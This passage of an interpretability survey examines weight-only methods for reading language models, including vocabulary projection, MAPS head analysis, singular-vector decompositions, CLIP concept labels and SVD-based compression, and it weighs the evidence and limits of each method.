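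Dar and colleagues also ran the model on 60 film reviews. At each layer, they compared the top tokens of the residual stream with those of the most active weight vectors. The overlap was larger than with a randomly chosen stream vector, so the projected weights reflect the stream at least partly. They then trained a smaller GPT-2 to judge film reviews and projected the changes in its weights. The changes to the keys often gave words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but the changes to the values did not. This is awkward for a database that takes its output tokens from down columns, which correspond to the values.

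If all models with the same vocabulary shared one embedding space, researchers could translate activations between them using only their embedding matrices. Dar and colleagues tried this by feeding translated activations from GPT-2 medium into the last three layers of the smaller film-review model. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70 percent accuracy, and the others did not clearly beat the 50 percent expected from guessing. The shared space seems real, but it's too approximate to rely on without a check.

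### Inferring what attention heads do

The most thorough test of weight reading concerns attention heads. In MAPS, the method of Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, a head becomes a table with one score for every pair of tokens:

```
M = E W_VO U
```

Here E has one row per token, U is the output matrix, and W_VO is the head's fixed value-output product. The entry for "France" and "Paris" is how much the head would add to the score of "Paris" if it attended only to an unmodified embedding of "France".

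Elhelo and Geva collect many word pairs for a relation, such as countries and their capitals, and count how often the second word is among a head's top 10 tokens for the first (the top 25 in Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary). They classify a head as implementing the relation if this happens for at least 15 percent of the pairs, a threshold they chose partly by comparing with randomly initialised heads. They also look at the bottom of the list, because a head can suppress a token as well as promote it. Between 20 and 36 percent of the heads they classified suppress the answers to at least one relation.

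They applied this to 20 relations in six models and compared the scores with the heads' outputs on prompts like "This is a document about England". In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for countries and capitals, and between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations when the head attended only to the relevant word. It was only 0.46 for products and their makers and 0.44 for works and their locations. For mapping a word to its last letter, it was 0.67, but fell to 0.36 when the head could attend to the whole prompt.

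Interventions gave stronger evidence. When Elhelo and Geva switched off the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores in Pythia 12B, its accuracy on capitals fell from 97 percent to zero, while its accuracy on unrelated tasks stayed at about 90 percent. Switching off random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95 percent. But switching off the heads for comparatives, such as "small" to "smaller", also cut accuracy on unrelated tasks from 92 to 63 percent. In the Llama models, the damage was often smaller. Because these experiments switched off up to 150 heads at once, or 250 in the largest model, they support a claim about the group of heads, not about each one.

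MAPS can also start from a head and look for its function. This requires choosing which of the billions of entries in M to read. Tokens with long embedding vectors tend to produce the highest scores whatever the head does, so Elhelo and Geva first pick the tokens whose embeddings the head amplifies most. In GPT-2 xl, the pairs they found this way had an average overlap of 1 percent with the highest-scoring pairs overall. The same bias can affect the list of tokens that a neuron promotes, since a token with a long output vector will appear on many lists.

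GPT-4o found a pattern in the selected token pairs for 62 percent of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. When people checked its answers, it was right about whether there was a pattern 80 percent of the time. It found patterns for 60 to 96 percent of heads in the middle and upper layers, but only 20 to 60 percent in the first and last ones. The early layers may compute things that can't be expressed well as pairs of tokens.

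MAPS supports a more general claim than a database entry does, because it draws on many word pairs and on tests in the running model. However, it covers only half of each head. It predicts what the head writes once it attends to "France", but not whether it will attend to that word, which depends on matrices that Elhelo and Geva did not analyse.

### Neurons with two reading vectors

The models in the key-value studies have no gates, so each neuron has only one candidate for the key. A neuron in a gated layer has two, the gate vector and the up vector. LARQL searches the gate rows, while Zhang and colleagues call the up vector the key and leave the gate out of their formula for simplicity.

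Gerstner and Schütze treat both as reading vectors and sort neurons by how their down column relates to each. They count a cosine similarity as clearly different from zero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5, which gives six classes:

| Up row and down column | Gate row and down column aligned | Gate row and down column unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
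| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron adds more of the direction it reads, and a depletion neuron removes it. The conditional versions do this only if the gate row also matches a separate direction in the residual stream. In a proportional change neuron, the up row determines how much of the gate's direction the neuron adds or subtracts. An orthogonal output neuron writes a direction unlike either of its reading vectors.

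In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons write to a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80 percent of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons carry out an early step in recalling facts, when the model adds related information to a name, but they have not tested this by switching the neurons off. Their classes also can't distinguish a neuron that amplifies "Ireland" from one that adds "Dublin", because related words can have similar vectors.

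In all twelve models, the gate and up rows of most neurons are close to orthogonal. A gate search therefore checks one of two conditions and ignores the other. The two rows can still test for the same thing, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to (1, 1). A neuron with these two rows is more selective than either row would suggest. Apart from small effects of Swish below zero, its activation is positive only if both coordinates of the stream are positive, whereas a neuron that used (1, 0) twice would need only the first to be positive.

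Gerstner and Schütze also examined individual neurons in OLMo-7B, using both projected weights and activations on 20 million tokens of training text. One neuron in layer 30 raises the score of "when", but only through negative activations. When tokens are ranked by their scores for the neuron's down column, "when" is therefore at the bottom of the list. Flipping the signs of both its up row and its down column would move "when" to the top. Unless a database stores both ends of the list, whether it links this neuron to "when" depends on an arbitrary sign.

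A depletion neuron in layer 31 is hard to interpret from weights alone. Based on its weights, it appears to remove "again" from the residual stream, and in some contexts it does. But when "again" is a plausible next word, for instance after "once", the gate score is slightly negative, Swish returns a small negative number, and the neuron strengthens "again". A search for high gate scores would miss this behavior. Gerstner and Schütze concede that they picked neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers, yet they still needed activations to find out what this one does.

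### The stream is not a token embedding

Projecting a feature's reading vector onto the vocabulary can give very misleading results. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe an example from a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with a large dictionary of rarely active features. Feature 8684 in layer 20 (L20F8684) is active on forms of the word "all", but when its reading vector was projected onto the token embeddings, the strongest matches were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". None of these tokens activates the feature when the model reads it.

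They then traced what activated the feature in the prompt "The team completed all". The embedding of "all" contributed 8.91, and L18F8684, a feature two layers earlier, contributed 8.03. Projection works well for L18F8684, whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL", and the embedding of "all" contributes 60.67 to its activation. The layer 20 feature therefore relies heavily on a direction that layer 18 writes after detecting the word. That direction need not resemble the embedding of "all". A search by embedding misses this route, even though it appears in the weights as a large dot product between what one feature writes and what the other reads.

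Transcoder features are not neurons, but weight-only descriptions would probably work no better for neurons, since researchers train transcoders to get features that are easier to interpret. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also found that 58.8 percent of transcoder features in GPT-2 small had a description in terms of tokens that survived a check with a forward pass, compared with 32.7 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 percent in Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-2 models, which Dar and colleagues mostly used, may therefore be an unusually favourable case.

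Many names span several tokens, which adds a further difficulty. The model has to combine the parts of a name like Phnom Penh in its early layers, because the embedding of "Penh" alone doesn't represent the city. Dar and colleagues used the average embedding of words like "cm", "kg" and "inches" to search for neurons about measurement. Averaging makes sense for words that share a topic, but an average of "New" and "York" ignores their order, and "New", which makes up half of it, has no particular connection to the city.

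Elhelo and Geva got more encouraging results when they repeated their correlation test with multi-token names, for 11 relations in three models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher than for single-token names or within 0.05 of it. In the other 11, it dropped by at most 0.13 and was still at least 0.63. The model apparently turns a multi-token name into something that the heads can treat like a single-token one. This supports classifying heads by their behaviour on single-token names. But because the model does this during the forward pass, the result doesn't give a database user a vector to search with for a multi-token name.

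Normalisation also makes the search differ from what the model computes. Before each feed-forward layer, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. Suppose the embedding of "France" has length 1, the earlier layers have added a vector of length 9 at right angles to it, and the model rescales the sum to length 1. The "France" part then shrinks to 0.11. For the neuron in the worked example, the gate score drops from 3 to 0.33, and the output of Swish falls by a factor of about 15.

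Dar and colleagues ignore normalisation because, they argue, it changes only a vector's size and not its direction. The division affects the scores of all neurons in a layer equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. It does affect how active a neuron becomes and how neurons compare between layers. Many models also multiply each dimension by a learned factor after dividing. This changes the vector's direction, so a search that omits these factors can misrank neurons even within a single layer.

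### Why browsing GPT-OSS gives noisy results

LARQL's documentation carries a warning about GPT-OSS, where browsing fails but inference works. In the README of its LARQL fork, Divinci AI attributes the noise in DESCRIBE and WALK to the four-bit precision of the weights. Rounding errors average out better in inference than in browsing, but they are probably too small to explain the problem.

If rounding moves each gate row by a tenth of its length in a direction unrelated to the query, the error in the gate score is about a tenth of the normal spread of scores among neurons unrelated to the query. A neuron that stood out clearly before rounding would still stand out afterwards. Larger errors, or errors that line up with common queries, could do more harm, but the README contains no evidence of either.

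OpenAI also released GPT-OSS with its expert weights in four-bit form, so the model itself runs on these weights. If INFER gives accurate answers with them, they are precise enough for the model's own computation. The README's options for other models make the explanation even less plausible. For Gemma 3 4B, users can store the weights in a different four-bit format, delete the separate file of gate rows and have LARQL rebuild it from the four-bit copy. The README includes no warning that this makes browsing noisy.

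A simpler explanation is that browsing uses a token embedding where the model would use the residual stream, a mismatch that exists at any precision. This may affect GPT-OSS more than Gemma because GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer, and a search across all of them compares the query with many neurons that the router would never use for that token. However, Divinci AI lists full-precision mixture-of-experts models as supporting DESCRIBE and WALK without any caveat, though the README shows no results for them.

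Someone could settle the question by rounding the gate rows of Gemma 3 4B to the format GPT-OSS uses and comparing the top ten neurons for a few hundred words before and after rounding. If the lists barely change, precision is not the cause. Comparing the neurons DESCRIBE returns with those most active when GPT-OSS reads the same words in a sentence would measure how much the missing forward pass matters.

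## When singular vectors match the features a model uses

In 2022, two researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed using singular vectors instead of neurons to read a language model's weights. Most of the neurons they looked at in GPT-2 seemed to mix unrelated topics, and they hoped the directions a matrix amplifies most would mix them less. Working mainly with GPT-2 medium, they decomposed the value-output product W_O W_V of individual attention heads and the input and output matrices of the feed-forward layers. They projected each singular vector onto the vocabulary and read the top tokens.

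Many of the lists had an obvious theme. In one head in layer 22, the second singular vector promoted words about writing and the seventh promoted words about social media. Another head had a vector with fire at one end of its list and ice at the other.

To find out how common this was, the two researchers checked the 40 strongest directions of all 24 feed-forward input matrices by hand, which took about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80 percent of its tokens fit one theme. Most directions in the first few layers failed, and more passed in later layers. They also had GPT-3 name themes for 30 directions per matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, with a second prompt to check its answers. GPT-3 produced a theme for about 70 to 80 percent of them, though the researchers warned that it tended to do so even for meaningless lists. In the hand labels, the strongest direction usually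 failed and weaker ones were harder to interpret, but GPT-3's answers didn't show this pattern.

This analysis did not require running GPT-2. As a control, the researchers decomposed matrices of random numbers and found no themes. The themes therefore come from training, but they could appear even if the singular vectors were not the directions the model uses. One commenter pointed out that latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, applies an SVD to a table of word counts and also gives dimensions with readable themes. The table contains statistics about which words occur together, but no computation.

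Other commenters objected to the limit on the number of directions and pointed out that an SVD becomes unstable when singular values are close together. One of the researchers replied that the singular values of the attention head in question were far enough apart.

### How an SVD can mix features

When two singular values are equal, we can rotate their read directions within the plane they span, rotate their write directions to match, and get another valid decomposition of the same matrix. A near tie causes almost as much trouble. Take this matrix:

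```
[ 1.01  0.01 ]
[ 0.01  1.00 ]
```

Without the two off-diagonal entries of 0.01, the matrix's singular vectors would be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Those entries rotate the vectors by 32 degrees. If the top left entry were 2 instead of 1.01, the rotation would be only 0.6 degrees.

Rounding a model's weights to four bits can change the singular vectors whose singular values are nearly equal. Divinci AI's files for DeepSeek-V4-Pro leave out the singular values, so their users can't tell which vectors are affected.

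Distinct singular values make the vectors unique up to sign, but unique vectors can still be mixtures. Suppose a matrix reads two features, f1 = (1, 0) and f2 = (0.6, 0.8), with equal strength, and writes them to orthogonal outputs:

```
M = [ 1    0   ]        M^T M = [ 1.36  0.48 ]
    [ 0.6  0.8 ]                [ 0.48  0.64 ]
```

The read directions v_i are the eigenvectors of M^T M. The first, (0.894, 0.447), has singular value 1.26 and is proportional to f1 + f2. The second, (0.447, −0.894), has singular value 0.63 and is proportional to f1 − f2. Neither is a feature, even though the rows of M are the two features.

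The first vector has a cosine similarity of 0.894 with both f1 and f2. Someone who knew only about f1 would probably consider this a good match and label the vector f1. A high similarity to one feature is therefore weak evidence of a match unless the similarity to other features is low.

The result depends on how much the features overlap and how strongly the matrix reads each of them:

| Features the matrix reads | Relative strengths | Singular vectors on the reading side |
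|---|---|---|
| f1 and f2 | 1 and 1 | Two mixtures |
| f1 and f2 | 3 and 1 | First matches f1 (0.998), second only resembles f2 (0.77) |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | Any orthogonal pair |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | The two features |
| Three features, 120 degrees apart | 1, 1 and 1 | Any orthogonal pair |

In the second row, the first singular vector matches the strong feature almost perfectly, but the second matches the weak feature less well because it has to be orthogonal to the first. The SVD recovers both features only in the fourth row, where they are orthogonal and the matrix reads them with different strengths. Recovering both also requires the write directions to be orthogonal.

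The last row is the example of superposition from the first section, with three features in two dimensions. Its singular values are equal, so the singular vectors contain no information about the features. If a feed-forward layer reads thousands of overlapping features, its SVD may have the same problem. An attention head has a much lower rank and may read only a few features, so its singular vectors are more likely to match them.

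### A toy model with known features

In a real model, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with the singular vectors. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, therefore built a toy model in which they could see both. They studied the part of an attention head that decides where to attend. If x is the vector at the position doing the attending (the query) and y is the vector at a position it might attend to (the key), the head computes the score

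```
x^T Ω y        where Ω = W_Q^T W_K
```

Both sides of Ω read from the residual stream, so its left singular vectors are candidate features of the query and its right singular vectors are candidate features of the key. The researchers at Conjecture had little success with these matrices, possibly because a head can attend based on position or grammar, which a list of tokens can't represent well.

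The toy model represents 20 features as directions in 10 dimensions. Each token is the sum of the features present in it, each with a random strength, and the model learns to recover the features from the sum. One attention head also learns to attend whenever one chosen feature is in the query and another is in the key. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together.

Without the head, the features formed ten pairs pointing in opposite directions. Once the head had to attend to one pair of features, the top left singular vector of Ω lined up with the first feature and the top right one with the second. Both features also became orthogonal to all the others. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head attended to 20 pairs, and each of the 40 features matched a singular vector. In runs with four pairs, the average cosine similarity over five random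 seeds was at least 0.997 for every feature, well above the 0.894 for the mixture in the two-feature example.

In the runs with several pairs, Franco and colleagues gave each pair a different target score. With 20 pairs, for example, the scores fell from 26 to 7 in steps of one. This keeps the singular values apart, so the experiments don't show what happens when a head responds equally strongly to two features.

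Alignment also failed for rare features. When each feature was present in 3.8 percent of tokens, about half of the expected matches disappeared. Many features in language models are much rarer, such as the Neuronpedia feature that is active on one token in 7,700. The likely cause is that the toy model's training data contained too few examples of each pair. Language models train on far more data, so the 3.8 percent threshold probably doesn't apply to them.

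When the pairs outnumbered the head's dimensions, the extra pairs shared the weakest singular vector, and the head could no longer distinguish them from one another. Most of the other singular vectors still matched one feature each.

### What the theorems require

The paper also proves when alignment should occur. Let Σ be the sum of f f^T over all features f that can occur in the query. If the features are fixed and the head should attend to a single pair, the best Ω has rank one, and its left singular vector is proportional to

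```
Σ^(-1) f
```

where f is the query feature of that pair. The same formula holds for the key. Multiplying by Σ^(-1) corrects for overlap with other features. In the two-feature example, a head that should respond to f1 and ignore f2 gets the read direction (0.8, −0.6). This is orthogonal to f2, so the head ignores it completely, but its cosine similarity with f1 is only 0.8. The best direction for detecting a feature is thus not always the direction that represents it. Someone who projects (0.8, −0.6) onto the vocabulary would see tokens for f1 mixed with the opposite of f2.

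The two directions agree when the features are spread evenly enough that Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Three features 120 degrees apart meet this condition. A head that attends to only one of them has exactly that feature as its singular vector, despite the superposition. The matrix in the last row of the table above instead read all three.

The theorem bounds the error when features are only roughly evenly spread. If Σ differs from a multiple of the identity by 5 percent on both sides (measured by the largest stretch of the difference), the singular vectors lie within about 15 degrees of the features. At 10 percent, the bound rises to 52 degrees. The actual error may be smaller, but the theorem alone provides little information about a language model, whose features may be far from evenly spread. Franco and colleagues concede that some singular vectors in real models may instead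 match directions that are overrepresented among the features.

Another theorem explains why features become orthogonal. It assumes that the singular vectors already match one pair of features and that training penalises overlap with a second pair. If the second pair can be orthogonal to the first without making attention worse, training will end with the two pairs orthogonal. This mechanism would turn cases like the second row of the table into cases like the fourth. However, the theorems cover only one head, with either the features or the weights fixed. In a real model, many heads read the same features and may pull them in different directions.

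### Testing for alignment in Pythia and GPT-2

Franco and colleagues then looked for a consequence of alignment that they could test without knowing the features. An SVD splits the attention score into a sum:

```
x^T Ω y = sum over i of   (x · u_i) · s_i · (v_i · y)
```

If the singular vectors match features and only a few of those features are present, a few terms should make up most of the score. Attention depends on how a score compares with the others, so the researchers first subtracted the average score of the other positions.

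They tested this on Pythia-160M, for which saved copies from throughout training are available. The prompt mentioned Simon and Andrew and then had Simon give a basketball to someone, so the model should predict "Andrew". This task, indirect object identification, is a standard test in interpretability research. The researchers looked only at heads and token pairs that an earlier study had linked to the task. During training, the scores came to depend on fewer singular vectors. By the end, one to four were typically enough to reach the full score, and the number was also small in most cases in GPT-2.

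As a control, they rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values the same, and the sparsity disappeared. The rotation also preserves the matrix's rank, so neither the rank nor the singular values can explain the sparsity. This is a much better control than a matrix of random numbers, because it tests whether the particular directions matter. The directions with the largest contributions often had some of the smallest singular values, so databases that keep only the directions with the largest singular values can miss them.

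The count of one to four may be too low, because terms can cancel. If four terms are 10, 6, −5 and −3, their total is 8, which is less than the first term alone. The method would count only one singular vector, although all four have a substantial effect.

A sparse score can also come from singular vectors that mix features. Suppose the matrix M from the two-feature example computes attention scores, with query (1, 0) paired with f1 and query (0, 1) paired with f2. Each pair scores 1, with 0.8 coming from the first singular vector and 0.2 from the second. The split looks fairly sparse, but the first vector mixes the two features and contributes the same amount to both pairs.

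The decomposition uses only weights, but the test needs a forward pass to supply x and y, and the choice of heads came from earlier experiments on the running model. In their February preprint, Franco and colleagues wrote that several earlier studies had made alignment an "implicit assumption". In the ICML abstract of *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, they call alignment an observation. But the preprint also states that, in real models, nobody can conclusively establish that a singular vector aligns with a feature without already knowing how the model represents that feature.

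### Several functions in one head

One of those earlier studies, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), examined communication between attention heads. According to Franco and colleagues' summary, it found that information passes between layers in low-rank subspaces defined by the heads' singular vectors. If so, interpreting a singular vector may require finding which later head reads it. Vocabulary projection could miss such a signal, as with the transcoder feature for "all".

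Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, studied directions within individual heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small. They computed the SVD of every matrix from the weights, gave each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1, and trained the masks on prompts for a task while keeping the model's weights frozen. The training rewarded predictions close to the original model's and penalised every direction that stayed in use. For most matrices, the masked-out directions received activations from a corrupted prompt that called for a different answer, so the model couldn't use them to solve the task.

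They applied this to indirect object identification, to a task where the model has to continue with a larger number, and to one where it has to choose "he" or "she":

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence from the full model | Exact match | Accuracy, masked / full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.79 |
| Larger number | 95.2% | 0.23 | 0.33 | not applicable |
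| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.77 |

KL divergence measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the masked model makes the same top prediction as the full one. Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss on the last two tasks as minimal, which fits the pronoun task but is hard to reconcile with an exact match of 0.33 on the other. Exact match may be low partly because several larger numbers are acceptable, so the two models can give different answers that are both right.

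The learned directions reproduced the model's predictions better than comparable selections made at random or by singular value size. This shows that some singular directions matter more for a task than others, but all three selections draw from the same set of singular vectors, so the comparison doesn't test whether those vectors are the right units. Someone could test that by training masks on randomly rotated directions and comparing how many the model needs. This would be equivalent to the rotation control for attention scores.

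The most interesting results concern a single head, the one that researchers call 9.6. Earlier studies described it as a "name mover", which copies a name from earlier in the sentence. Ahmad and colleagues found different roles for its singular directions by looking at activations on the task prompts:

- Direction 1 responds to the first token of the prompt 20 to 25 times as strongly as to later ones.
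- Direction 7 gives names an average score of 3.52 and words for actions, such as "went", an average of −4.44.
- Direction 28 responds to names, sometimes more strongly at the first mention. In one prompt, "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.

If these descriptions are accurate, a single label for the head would hide several functions. But the descriptions come from prompts about people giving things to each other, and direction 7 might separate quite different kinds of words in a cookbook.

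For the pronoun task, the researchers also intervened on the gender-related singular directions, replacing the activation along them with the average from prompts about the opposite gender. This flipped the model's answers, but to get near-complete reversal they had to amplify the directions, by a factor of 20 in one set of results. The directions can clearly control the answer, but at that strength they may do more than they do in normal use. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that treating singular directions as causal subroutines "lacks formal justification".

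### The nonlinearity in feed-forward layers

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) applies a similar idea to feed-forward layers in the GPT-2 family. It pairs a "detector", a singular vector that detects a pattern in the input, with an "effector", a vector the layer then writes. Both come from the weights, without any training. A second step measures how much each pair contributes to a prediction. That contribution depends on the input, so measuring it requires a forward pass. The method is orders of magnitude faster than training SAEs or similar networks. This speed is useful for finding candidates in a large model, but it isn't evidence that singular vectors are better units than other directions.

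Feed-forward layers are harder to decompose than attention heads because they apply a nonlinear function to each neuron between reading and writing. For example, the matrix from the first section, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), has (1, −1)/√2 as its second read direction. An input in this direction gives the two neurons values of 2.12 and −0.71. If the function sets negative values to zero, only the first neuron is active. If the input points the opposite way, only the second neuron is active, with a value of 0.71. Opposite inputs along one singular direction can therefore make the layer write two unrelated vectors.

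How much one direction contributes also depends on which others are present, even in a layer with two neurons. An input along the first read direction, (1, 1)/√2, gives activations of 2.12 and 6.36. When both directions are present, the activations are 4.24 and 5.66, but the two separate results sum to 4.24 and 6.36.

Gated layers complicate this because W_gate and W_up each have their own singular vectors, and a strong direction in one may be weak or absent in the other. GPT-2 has no gates, so finding singular vectors that match features there is weak evidence that the same holds for the gate matrices Divinci AI decomposed for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.

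### Labels without images in CLIP

CLIP offers a better way to label singular vectors than a list of tokens. It has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Gentile and colleagues used this to describe what heads in the image encoder write. They decomposed the value-output matrices of all 64 heads in the last four layers, which gave 64 singular vectors per head. They then compared each write direction with the text vectors of concepts from ConceptNet, a large collection of words and phrases.

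Picking only the concepts most similar to a vector gives narrow descriptions, so a vector for "a red apple" might get only words for red. The researchers therefore built each vector as a sum of a few concepts with positive weights. At each step, their algorithm adds a concept that accounts for part of what is still missing and also fits the concepts already chosen. One vector in the last layer was described as "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two similar phrases. Another, in an earlier layer, combined "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that it represents pairs.

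Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free because it uses no images. The text encoder still has to process the ConceptNet phrases, so the method isn't strictly weight-only in the sense used here. The image encoder, whose weights they explain, doesn't have to run.

They did use images to check the labels. For each singular vector, they retrieved the most similar images from a set of 12 million, and another model rated how well the images fit the label. The ratings were consistently high, especially in the last layer. When they replaced the last layer's singular vectors with sums of concept vectors, CLIP classified images almost as well as before. Even with 50 concepts per vector, no method rebuilt all the vectors perfectly, so some vectors probably contain something the concepts can't express.

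Further evidence came from an intervention on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. Gentile and colleagues set the singular values of vectors with background-related labels to zero. Accuracy rose from 73.5 to 82.7 percent, and from 47.9 to 70.6 percent in the group of images where CLIP did worst. Removing the same number of singular vectors at random lowered both figures slightly, so the labels helped to pick the right ones. An older method that removes whole heads reached 81.8 and 68.0 percent, so most of the improvement was possible without looking inside the heads. The random control, like the one in *Beyond Components*, compares singular vectors with each other and not with directions from a rotated basis.

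The same approach was less successful at suppressing violent and sexual content. When the query was an unsafe caption, the matching safe image appeared in the top ten results in 29.5 percent of searches, up only slightly from 29.3 percent. The relevant information may be in other layers, or in directions that the labels didn't identify.

Language models have no second encoder that maps any phrase to a vector in the same space. Their output matrix is the nearest substitute, but it covers only single tokens. CLIP also lets researchers compare a vector directly with the final image representation. The study covers only the last four layers, where that comparison should work best, so its results are more likely to carry over to the late layers of language models than to the early ones.

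### Decomposing the difference between two models

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task, makes another kind of decomposition possible. Instead of a whole matrix, researchers can decompose the change:

```
ΔW = W_finetuned − W_base
```

Everything that fine-tuning leaves alone cancels out. Suppose the base model has the matrix M from the two-feature example, and fine-tuning makes it read f2 more strongly, by 0.5:

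```
[ 1    0   ]     [ 1    0   ]     [ 0    0   ]
[ 0.9  1.2 ]  −  [ 0.6  0.8 ]  =  [ 0.3  0.4 ]
```

The difference has one nonzero singular value, 0.5, and its read direction is (0.6, 0.8), which is f2. The top read direction of the full matrix has only moved from (0.894, 0.447) to (0.764, 0.645), and both of these are mixtures of features.

A large model may read thousands of features through a matrix, but fine-tuning it on a narrow task may change how it reads just a few of them. With fewer features than dimensions, there is less pressure for them to overlap. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, limits the change further by restricting ΔW to a low rank, which leaves only a few singular vectors to examine. Researchers often know what the fine-tuning was for, which helps them interpret the vectors.

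Gentile and colleagues tested this on CLIP by fine-tuning it to recognise flowers, pets or birds, both with LoRA and by updating the weights in full. The singular vectors of the complete value-output matrices barely changed, but those of the difference between the fine-tuned and original matrices mostly had labels related to the new task, such as "alpine flowers" for the flower dataset and "egyptian mau", a breed of cat, for the pets. A language model judged whether each label was relevant. It would help to know how many singular vectors of the original heads the same language model would link to flowers, pets or birds. The number may not be zero, because CLIP could already recognise many of them.

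In language models, *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) likewise decomposes the difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one. This could help check a fine-tuned model from an unknown source if the base model is available. The decomposition describes only what fine-tuning changed. If the base model already has a feature and fine-tuning only connects it to a new behaviour, the change may appear in a different matrix from the one that detects the feature. The difference can also contain mixtures of features, for example when fine-tuning strengthens two overlapping features equally.

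Computing ΔW by subtraction requires the complete matrices of both models, which two full LARQL extractions contain. Two files of top singular vectors aren't enough, because a flipped sign or nearly equal singular values can make the vectors look different even when the underlying matrices are almost the same.

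## What the weights leave undetermined about the computation

Flipped signs and near-ties between singular values cause problems when someone has kept only part of a decomposition. Keeping all the weights avoids these problems. The strongest argument for weight-only analysis is that the full weights determine the model's output for every possible input, so in principle no information is missing.

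This is true of the function, but people usually consult a database to find out which parts of a model matter, and that also depends on which inputs occur. For example, an online shop's shipping calculator may have a rule for every country, but nobody can tell from its code which rules handle most orders.

A language model's weights contain information about which texts are likely, so text written by the model could serve to some extent as a sample of inputs. But generating text takes forward passes, so the analysis would no longer be weight-only. The sample would also reflect what the model tends to write, which may differ a lot from what its users send.

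### A strong direction with little effect

Suppose a matrix has two singular directions, with singular values 10 and 1. Because the write directions are orthogonal, the variance of the output is a simple sum:

```
output variance = sum over i of   s_i² · (variance of v_i · x)
```

If the inputs vary much more along the second direction, it dominates:

| Direction | Singular value | Input variance | Output variance |
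|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The first direction accounts for 99 percent of the sum of squared singular values but only 1 percent of the output variance. A database that kept only this direction would miss the other 99 percent of the output variance on these inputs. The input variances can't be computed from the matrix alone, because they depend on the text and on all the earlier layers.

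### Evidence from compression

People who compress models have to decide which directions to delete, so their results test whether singular values measure importance. Storing k singular directions of an m×n matrix takes k(m + n) numbers, so shrinking a 4,096×4,096 matrix by 20 percent means keeping only the 1,638 directions with the largest singular values. No other matrix of that rank is closer to the original in summed squared error over the entries. If singular values measured importance, this truncation should do little damage to the model.

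Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, compared several ways of doing this to LLaMA-7B, a Meta model. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better:

| Method | Activation data it uses | Perplexity after 20% compression |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | Not applicable | 5.68 |
| Plain SVD | None | 20,061 |
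| ASVD | Average size of each input dimension | 11.14 |
| SVD-LLM | Sizes and correlations of all input dimensions | 7.94 |

After plain SVD, LLaMA is not far from guessing at random among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. In *ASVD*, Yuan, Shang and colleagues (2023) explain that some input dimensions have very large values, which can turn a small error in the weights into a huge error in the output. They multiply each column of the weight matrix by the typical size of its input (raised to an adjustable power), compute the SVD and then undo the scaling.

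Wang and colleagues refine this step. They collect activations X from 256 text samples, find a matrix S with SS^T = XX^T, and decompose WS instead of W. Each singular value of WS then equals the output error that deleting its direction would cause. In the two-direction example, S multiplies the first direction by 0.1 and the second by 10, which reverses their order by changing the singular values from 10 and 1 to 1 and 10.

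In general, both the directions and their order change. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026), which builds on this method, notes that the read directions are no longer orthogonal once the scaling is undone. An activation-aware index of DeepSeek's experts would therefore contain different vectors from those Divinci AI published.

The compression results exaggerate the problem somewhat. Errors accumulate across layers, so a moderately bad choice in each matrix can ruin the whole model. The damage is also smaller in larger models. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA had a perplexity of 11.27 with plain SVD, compared with 6.58 with SVD-LLM. But Divinci AI's files keep only 64 of 3,072 directions per gate matrix, a far smaller share than in any of these tests.

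The best choice of directions also depends on which text is sampled. When Wang and colleagues took their samples from C4, a collection of web pages, instead of Wikipedia, perplexity on C4 fell from 15.84 to 13.77, while perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 7.94 to 8.62. These changes are small compared with the failure of plain SVD, so sampling almost any ordinary text is much better than using none.

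*Compressing Transformers: Features Are Low-Rank, but Weights Are Not!* (Yu and Wu, 2023) reports that a weight matrix has many directions of similar strength, but the activations, which the paper calls features, mostly vary along a few directions. Yu and Wu used this pattern to remove a third of an image model's parameters with a loss of only 0.23 percentage points of accuracy, using 2,000 unlabelled images. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports the same pattern in large language models.

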